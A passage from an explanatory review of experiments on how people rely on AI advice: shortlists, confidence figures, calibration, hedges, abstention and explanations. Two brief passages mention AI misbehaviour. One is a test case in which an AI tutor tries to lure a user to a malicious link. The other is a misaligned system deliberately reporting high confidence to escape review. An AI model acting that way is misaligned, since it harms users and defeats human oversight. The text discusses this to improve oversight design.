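| Help | Correct when the model was right (46 questions) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
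| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people the model's top two answers produced a statistically significant gain only on questions the model got right. Xu and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as over-reliance. The gain on questions the model got wrong was smaller, but a rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, seeing two answers didn't push people below their unaided level, as the full display of reasoning and verdict did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. This is mildly encouraging, although people who get only 19% right unaided have little room to do worse.

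Workers adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a slight ability to tell when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, workers who adopted a suggestion were correct 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. Workers who rejected the suggestions did little better, at 28.9%, so even those who caught the error often failed to find the right answer.

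Two wrong suggestions misled most people on some questions but not on others. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, neither suggestion was right and most assisted workers were wrong, although most unaided workers were right. On another 18, most assisted workers were right despite two wrong suggestions. Many of these 18 were factual questions or logic puzzles where a suggestion was nearly right and easy to correct. People seemed to go wrong more often on tedious questions, where they could skip the work by accepting a suggestion.

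The subtasks showed no such asymmetry, but they also brought no overall gain. Xu and colleagues link the lack of over-reliance to workers not seeing the model's answers, but they also describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to each subtask, so the cause is unclear. The method helped with questions that split into separate look-ups but failed on every question about deception in the test set. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which shows that a list of subtasks can omit the important question, much as a list of answers can omit the right one.

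### Whether people favour the first entry

Xu and colleagues also looked at questions that most assisted workers got wrong even though one of the two suggestions was right. Seven of these came from two sets of hard reasoning and science questions, and in those the right answer was often the second suggestion. Xu and colleagues suspect that people settle on the first suggestion and discount the other. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, half of the 26 people who said they trusted the prediction sets reported focusing on the top entries.

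Preferring the first entry is reasonable if the model lists its most probable answer first. To test whether position itself affects people's choices, researchers would need to show different people the same answers in different orders. They could do this easily by planting a wrong answer and listing it first for some reviewers and third for others.

### Closer to a recommendation

The evidence suggests that people treat a shortlist more like a recommendation than like information. They choose between its entries but seldom look beyond them. Workers in Cresswell and colleagues' study could pick any answer, yet they chose one from the shortlist in 92% to 99% of cases. When the shortlists varied in length, this rate was close to the share of shortlists that contained the correct answer. The researchers take this as a possible sign that people knew when to trust the shortlists, but the two rates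 could also match if people rejected some shortlists that contained the correct answer and accepted others that didn't.

With the ordinary images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 95% of people shown the top ten and 90% of people shown sets took all their answers from the display, compared with 39% of people shown a single suggestion. Relying on a longer list is partly sensible, because it is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also means that fewer people looked elsewhere when it didn't.

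How a person uses the list probably matters as well. Hullman and colleagues describe people who reach their own answer and then check whether the list contains it, and others who use the list to narrow down what they consider. People who reach their own answer first can still notice that the list omits it, but those who start from the list may never think of an answer that isn't on it.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes systems that require experts to pick an answer from the set. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately under this rule than when they could choose freely. But the rule guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that the system can therefore cause errors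 by people who would have been right alone, and finds a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

A company that cares about missed errors should give reviewers an easy way to go outside the list, such as a search box or a "none of these" button that doesn't require them to supply the right answer immediately. Its trials should include some lists that deliberately omit the right answer, and count how often reviewers go outside them. Average accuracy across all lists would mostly measure how well people choose when the right answer is listed.

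## Showing how confident the system is

A system can show doubt through a longer prediction set or a numerical confidence figure. "Confidence: 90%" beside the wrong verdict on the Forth Bridge sentence would encourage the rater to move on, but "Confidence: 55%" might prompt her to recheck the sources. Whether the figure can help her depends on its calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse, and on how well she does on the cases where the system is weak.

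### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, of all the recommendations shown with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, a company can group past recommendations by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. The table shows these counts for three invented systems, each of which got 700 out of 1,000 recommendations right.

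| System | Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| B | 40% | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| C | 99% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| C | 85% | 400 | 160 | 40% |

System A always shows 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But this figure doesn't help a reviewer find errors, because right and wrong recommendations get the same number. If she has time to check 400 of 1,000 recommendations, those 400 would include about 120 of the 300 errors, no better than choosing at random. With system B, she can check the 400 recommendations marked 40%, which include 240 of the errors.

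System C is badly overconfident, but it sorts the cases exactly as system B does. A reviewer who has learned that 85% is a bad sign can therefore find the same 240 errors, while one who believes the figure will probably check none of them.

Systems B and C discriminate, meaning their confidence is usually higher when they are right than when they are wrong. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 is perfect. System A scores 0.5, and B and C both score 0.79. Expected calibration error measures calibration by grouping cases with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by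 the number of cases in each group. Systems A and B score 0, and system C scores 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.45, or about 0.23.

Calibrating a real model does not necessarily make it better at flagging its errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as it picked puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. It chose the right piece 53% of the time but gave its choices an average probability of 97%. Rescaling the probabilities with a single constant lowered their average to 53% and the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. The AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right choices from wrong ones, stayed about the same, at 0.62 compared with 0.64. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave similar results, with a calibration error of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65.

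Poelitz and colleagues also found that adding pieces that looked like the right one raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty that the models reported. The models tended to choose a look-alike with nearly as much confidence as when they chose the right piece. Matching the year 1882 to the wrong event in a bridge's history seems to be a similar error, so a rater should not count on seeing a low confidence figure when it happens.

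Even good discrimination improves decisions only if people can do better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Suppose a reviewer follows system B when it shows 90% and uses her own judgement on the 400 cases where it shows 40%. If she gets 60% of those cases right, the total number of correct decisions rises from 700 to 780. If she gets only 40% right, the same as the AI, it stays at 700. Jain and colleagues found a small gain of this kind when they gave people the sentences on which their fact-checking assistant was least confident.

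### Pilots with a changing confidence display

Pilots in the earlier icing experiment had no indication of when to doubt their aid. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether a confidence display would help. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, like someone using system A. The other group saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

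Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. The reversals matter because a pilot who has followed a wrong recommendation may still recover if she has a reason to doubt it. A catch rate that counted only first responses would leave out these recoveries.

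Both groups had the aid, so the comparison doesn't show whether pilots with the confidence display did better than they would have without the aid. This matters because wrong information did so much harm in the earlier experiment. Pilots also have the advantage of soon seeing whether their response is working, while a fact-checker or a doctor may never find out.

Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, found no benefit from showing the system's confidence when the task was slower and more complicated. People chose a Medicare prescription drug plan with the help of an automated aid. Some saw its confidence in one of several forms, including a face whose expression changed. Trust and performance did not differ between the people who saw it and those who didn't. Price doubted that people had used the information. Comparing many plans already takes attention and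 memory, and confidence information is one more thing to consider.

### Better trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed that people can respond sensibly to an AI's stated confidence without benefiting from it. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, gave their own answer, and then chose whether to use the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

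After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, with eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so cases where the AI had low confidence were more common than in ordinary use. Workers who couldn't see the AI's confidence relied on the AI about equally at every level. Workers who could see it relied on the AI much more than the others did when its confidence was above 80%, and about as much when it was lower. This happened even when workers couldn't see the AI's prediction before handing over a case to it.

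But the workers' final answers were no more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band, though by less in the lowest ones. When the AI's confidence was high, most workers had already given the same answer. When it was low, the case was usually hard for them too, so relying on their own judgement didn't help. In the formula for system B, the difference in accuracy was zero or negative.

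Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by training a version without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling those workers that they had information it lacked. This did not significantly change how much workers relied on the AI. The restricted version was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84%), so the extra fact may not have helped much. With only nine workers in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

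People trust a recommendation more when the system shows high confidence in it, and are less likely to question it. This is a concern for a company worried about missed errors, because some high-confidence recommendations are wrong.

### Errors that carry high confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured the effect of misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, people saw a recommendation labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half were right.

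On the eight puzzles where the label was helpful (high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice), people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first answer to last. On the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The researchers' index of automation bias was about three times as high for wrong advice labeled high confidence as for wrong advice labeled low confidence. Low confidence on right advice also did harm, because people often rejected the advice.

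Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well the labels separate correct advice from incorrect advice. A calibrated system that shows 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, and those errors will carry the same label as its correct advice. Everyone also saw the same advice with the same label on each puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

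Another pair of online experiments, with 126 people each, varied the AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. People had to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% (calibrated) for another and 80% (overconfident) for the third. The misuse rate, which measures how often people follow wrong advice, was 28% with the calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. Only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high.

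In the second experiment, the researchers told people in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. This time, 74% of people recognised the overconfident AI as such, and the misuse rate fell to about 32%. But people also rejected more good advice, and the warning seems to have helped less than correcting the confidence figures would have. With the overconfident AI, accuracy rose by 8.0 points between first and final answers, which was not significantly different from the rise without the warning. With the calibrated AI, it rose by 12.5 points. People who learned that the confidence figures were unreliable also lost trust in the predictions themselves, although these were as accurate as before.

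### Learning to read a biased figure

With enough feedback, people can correct for a biased confidence figure. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and the AI's confidence in that answer. People judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The animation had equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence figure was their only clue.

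People with an overconfident AI were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Li and Steyvers describe how a person reads the figure with this equation:

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the stated confidence, *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to changes in the stated confidence. Someone who took every figure at face value would have a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. The estimated average starting values were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, so a typical person would at first read 90% as about 89%, but 50% as about 65% and 10% as about 29%. People therefore began by overestimating the AI's chance of being right when the figure was low, and low figures are the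 ones that should prompt a check. After each trial, the model adjusts *b* and *w* according to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected.

The experiment made learning easy. People had feedback on all 50 trials, and the confidence figures separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%. GPT-4.1's confidence in the puzzle task was much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.65. Feedback could teach people to treat system C's 85% as a warning, but it could not help them find system A's errors. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

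Showing the AI's confidence may also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's stated confidence. If this happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, her own certainty becomes a less useful guide to which of them is more likely to be right.

But high confidence doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements, such as accounts of car accidents, were truthful. The more confident the AI was, the further people departed from its judgement, especially when it classified a statement as deceptive. This could partly reflect how the study measured disagreement, because a prediction near the end of a scale leaves more room to move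 away. But Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and want to avoid the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Reviewers of fraud alerts might show the same reluctance, so results from city photographs may not apply to accusations.

### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots usually answer in fluent prose with no figure attached, so readers depend on the wording for any sign of doubt. A phrase that expresses doubt is called a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in an experiment with 404 people. Hedges in the first person, such as the one in the title, made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. Their accuracy improved. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. (*Referential Uncertainty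 in Human-AI Collaboration* describes this experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, but the paper's own abstract reports one.)

Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Designers therefore can't assume that every expression of doubt will work, although this result doesn't prove that first-person wording is better. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the exact words on users.

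The choice of which answers to hedge matters at least as much. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task from the viewpoint of the person giving instructions, who could not see the AI's board. For each move, people could accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. In the next table, any response other than accepting a move counts as rejecting it, and the d′ values are calculated from the average rates.

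| What people saw | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 22% | 21% | 0.0 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.6 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 64% | 26% | 1.0 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |

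With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often just repeated the instruction, so a message like "I placed the pink piece" did not show which pink piece it had used. A precise description let people compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for. With these descriptions, people caught wrong moves twice as often and overrode correct moves no more often, even though the descriptions expressed no doubt.

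Adding well-placed hedges raised the catch rate further, to nearly the level of people who could see the board. But the researchers placed those hedges using the right answers, which no product could do. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so these hedges were hardly better than random ones.

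People paid attention to these badly placed hedges anyway. When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people found the lack of one reassuring. The overall differences between these hedges and the plain description were not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that badly placed hedges don't help and may do harm.

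Expressing uncertainty may be most useful when the reader has something to check. In a preliminary experiment on chatbot answers with citations, people opened the citations more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. They were also less likely to adopt answers that didn't match the cited source, while the uncertainty had little effect on whether they adopted answers that did match. For the Forth Bridge sentence, a note that 1882 might be the year work began would show the rater which fact she needs to check, whereas "I'm not completely sure" would leave her to work that out herself.

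### Withholding advice

A system can also abstain, giving no advice when its confidence is low. If system B abstained on its 400 doubtful cases, it would make 600 recommendations with 60 errors instead of 1,000 with 300. The reviewer would have to handle the 400 cases alone. She might also check the other 600 less carefully, since she would know the system gives advice only when its confidence is high.

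*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how abstention affects people's response to later advice. In it, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of them. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but they chose the two decisions without advice at random. They then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

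| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people who considered themselves experts and those who didn't, although the fall among the non-experts could be due to chance. The self-described experts seemed to find an AI that didn't comment on everything less tiring.

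The design leaves another explanation open. Each decision had two good options. In cases where the second group saw no advice, the system advised the first group to switch from one good option to the other. Confident people may have found this annoying and so reacted to the needless contradiction more than to constant advice.

All the advice in the experiment was also correct, so the experiment could not test whether people would catch errors. Self-rated experts who become more willing to accept advice after seeing an AI abstain will benefit if it abstains on the right cases, but here it abstained more or less at random, which gave them no good reason to trust it more.

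When a request is unclear, a system can ask a question instead of abstaining. Poelitz and colleagues found that language models seldom did this. In the puzzle task, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on instructions that had originally led to a wrong choice, so its questions were better targeted at errors than the hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty.

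### Confidence and effort

Showing high confidence can also lead people to make less effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to classify statements as true or false with help from an AI that gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true. People made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but this made their own judgements only slightly less precise.

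People made a larger mistake by relying too little on the AI. If the AI gave one of two answers probability *x*, accepting the more likely answer would have been right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever was greater. When the AI was confident, people were right significantly less often than if they had accepted that answer. They gave about the right weight to the AI's figure but too much to what they thought they knew. As a result, they could put less effort into a case and still override the AI too often.

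Agarwal and colleagues used people's accuracy at each probability shown by the AI to work out how much of its confidence to display. The accuracy curve was convex, so people do better on average when the display distinguishes between, say, a 50% case and a 90% case than when it shows 70% for both. If people must make every decision, the best policy is therefore to show them the full probability. A display with only three levels, still shown as probabilities, did about as well. This supports using fewer figures but doesn't show that colours or words would work equally well.

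When the system could decide some cases itself, the most accurate policy was to let it decide those where its confidence was high and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's confidence figure on those remaining cases added almost nothing. This policy treats all errors as equally bad and depends on the confidence being accurate. Nobody would review an error made with high confidence, whether it came from a change in the cases or from a misaligned system that reported high confidence on purpose. A company that adopts the policy should also send reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

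### A number, words, a refusal or nothing

Designers can largely settle whether to show the system's confidence by using past cases with known answers. They group the cases by the AI's confidence and compare its accuracy in each group with that of people working alone and people shown the recommendation. If the AI is about equally accurate in every group, it is better not to show confidence for individual cases. The figures can't help reviewers find errors, and differences between them would lead reviewers to check the wrong cases. The company can still tell reviewers how often the system is right overall.

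Numbers suit reviewers who handle many similar cases and regularly learn the outcomes, because they can learn what a figure means in practice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. Three confidence levels are probably enough if each comes with a frequency from recent cases, such as "right 6 times out of 10". A label alone is riskier because its meaning can vary. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another.

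Hedging in words is a better choice for people who use a chatbot occasionally and never see its track record. The hedge should name the doubtful fact and point to a source, and it should appear only where tests show errors are concentrated. If most answers carry a hedge, readers can't use it to choose which answers to check.

Withholding a recommendation makes sense for a group of cases in which people do better alone than with it, as long as someone competent will handle them. The system can still show the evidence it found, since people did best with quotations and no verdict on the sentences where the fact-checking assistant was least confident. The system should also explain why there is no recommendation, because a reviewer who sees only "No advice available" can't tell a difficult case from a technical fault.

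Any trial of these displays should include planted errors shown with high confidence as well as low. If all the planted errors are shown with low confidence, reviewers can score well by checking only low-confidence cases, and the trial won't test whether they catch high-confidence errors, which the display makes harder to catch.

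## Adding explanations

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation may want to know the reason for it as well as how confident the system is. The table shows several forms an explanation could take beside the wrong verdict on the Forth Bridge sentence.

| Kind of explanation | What the rater sees beside the verdict "Accurate" |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The words "opened in 1882", coloured because they counted most toward the verdict |
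| Written reason | "An article on the bridge gives the year 1882." |
| Reasons for and against | "For: one article gives the year 1882. Against: another gives 1890." |
| Component results | "Encyclopedia search: Accurate. News search: Accurate." |

Highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's answer. A written reason supports the answer but may not describe how the AI reached it. Component results are separate answers from different parts of a system or based on different kinds of data.

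### Two accounts of what explanations do

Designers hope that a bad reason will help people notice a bad answer. If the assistant was asked when a bridge opened and gave the reason "work on the bridge began in 1882", a rater could see that this doesn't establish the opening date. Another view is that almost any reason makes an answer more persuasive, because it looks like evidence and lets readers feel they have checked the answer.

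If bad reasons help people spot bad answers, explanations should raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate, so d′ should rise. If explanations only persuade people to accept the advice, both rates should fall, so d′ should stay about the same and *c* should rise.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help people catch bad recommendations, because when an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem throughout the earlier research. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's advice and explanations 75%. The explanations seemed to help, but people who had them were still less accurate than the AI alone.

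### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Workers who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI because it was right 84% of the time.

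The next table gives approximate average accuracy. The figures for people come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Recommendation and confidence | The same with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
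| LSAT questions | 65% | 58% | 70% | 69% |

People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence figure did not significantly improve their performance. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

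Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the recommendation and confidence. Most of those errors were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious mistakes.

Highlights can mislead readers. The AI wrongly called one book review positive and highlighted its most positive sentence, so a reader who stopped there would miss the negative ending. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting the most negative sentence whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. In each set of reviews, the AI's confidence was below that threshold for seven of its eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on these low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

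For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. This was a severe test of persuasion because the researcher wrote those arguments to sound convincing, whereas a model's own explanation of its mistake might have revealed it.

### Pooled results

Schemmer and colleagues pooled 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, between people who saw an explanation and people who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the analysis found no reliable gain. (Two of the 11 "explanations" were really confidence figures.)

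A larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 27 articles and compared 7,706 participants with and without explanations. It found a tiny average gain in performance of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. That is roughly one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment below. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

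The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Haag estimated a gain of 0.11 for feature-based explanations, such as highlights, a gain of 0.07 for similar examples, and a loss of 0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the AI's answer.

Both analyses measured overall accuracy, so even if the gain of one percentage point is real, it could come entirely from people accepting correct advice more often.

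### Used cars and a small amount of discrimination

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a recommendation based on the photographs and specifications together, and also judged each car from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Three car experts decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the combined recommendation was right 75% of the time.

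All four groups of 60 people saw the overall recommendation. One group saw only that, another also saw the two component results, a third also saw written explanations, and the fourth saw all three.

Across all groups, people overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of trials and right advice in 20.8%. These are shares of all trials, so they have to be divided by how often the advice was wrong or right:

catch rate = 9.7 / 25 = 39%

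false override rate = 20.8 / 75 = 28%

These rates give a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 1.2 for the people who sorted images in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. The overrides also show how little people discriminated between the AI's right and wrong answers. Of every 100 overrides, about 32 corrected an error by the AI, and the other 68 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Overriding the AI at random would have corrected an error 25 times in 100.

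The richer displays did not noticeably improve this, as the rates for each group show.

| Display | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 44% | 32% | 0.3 | 62% |
| With component results | 36% | 28% | 0.2 | 63% |
| With explanation | 40% | 28% | 0.3 | 64% |
| With both | 35% | 23% | 0.4 | 67% |

People who saw more information accepted more of the AI's recommendations, and their accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than they were. Even the best group did worse than the AI alone. For every 100 listings, people with the fullest display rejected about seven fewer correct recommendations than people with the plain recommendation, but accepted about two more wrong ones. On these figures, the plain recommendation is better if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting a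 correct one. That threshold is uncertain because the differences among the four groups in how often people caught errors could be due to chance.

### Agreement that carried no information

When the photographs and specifications pointed to the same verdict, showing people the component results raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25%. When they pointed to different verdicts, showing the results had almost no effect on either rate.

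People had no good reason to find the agreement reassuring. The researchers chose the listings so that the components agreed on half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, so the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the components agreed.

Participants didn't know this, and they received no feedback that could have taught them. Their response was not foolish, because agreement can be informative in a real product. But both component results came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Two verdicts from one model look like two independent appraisals on the screen, but they are much weaker support.

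Before showing component results, a company should check on past cases how often its system is right when those results agree and when they conflict. If the difference is small, the company should leave the component results out. If conflict predicts errors, the display could show them only when they conflict, along with how often the system has been right in such cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes something similar, but its experiment did not test it.

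### More confidence, no more accuracy

Explanations can also affect how sure people feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. They could change their own answer at each stage.

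| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly and did not improve their accuracy. On puzzles where they had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. Still, a company that sends cases to a second reviewer when the first is unsure should be wary of explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy.

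### Teams that were seldom misled

Experienced people with a firm first answer can be hard to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AI answers or come up with a new one.

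Teams started with the right answer 42.8% of the time and finished with it 81.7% of the time. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. This figure understates how often wrong advice led them to give up a right answer, because those cases include questions that the AI systems also answered correctly.

The experiment also cannot show whether explanations protected the teams, because every AI answer came with one. A researcher who watched the recordings judged that when teams revised an answer, they relied mainly on agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on the explanation in 4.4%. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed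 to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases.

The content of the explanations did seem to matter. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, Gor and colleagues found that people judged explanations partly by the wrong features. Coherent reasoning was a good predictor of whether an AI answer was right, but quotations and similarity to the question's wording better predicted whether people chose it. Use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both. These are correlations, and easier questions may have led to both better explanations and better decisions.

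### Explanations that helped people correct errors

Cohen and colleagues found a much clearer benefit with LSAT questions than with visual puzzles. Eighty students each answered ten questions with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. ChatGPT-5 generated the answers and one kind of explanation. A second kind was written by humans and came from the set Bansal and colleagues had used.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
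|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the AI-written explanations accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so persuasion alone cannot explain the result. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. A wrong answer counted as corrected only if the student rejected it and found the right one, so the share of wrong answers students caught may have been higher.

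One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so the student can compare each step with the passage and notice where the reasoning fails. ChatGPT-5 also explained its own answers, so its mistakes may have been visible in the text, unlike those in arguments that a researcher wrote to support a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues say the shared language of question and explanation was a likely factor, but they did not isolate the cause.

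This is the best result for ordinary written reasons in any of these experiments, though it rests on 20 students per group and ten questions, four of them with wrong advice. The paper reports identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Students with the AI-written explanations still corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

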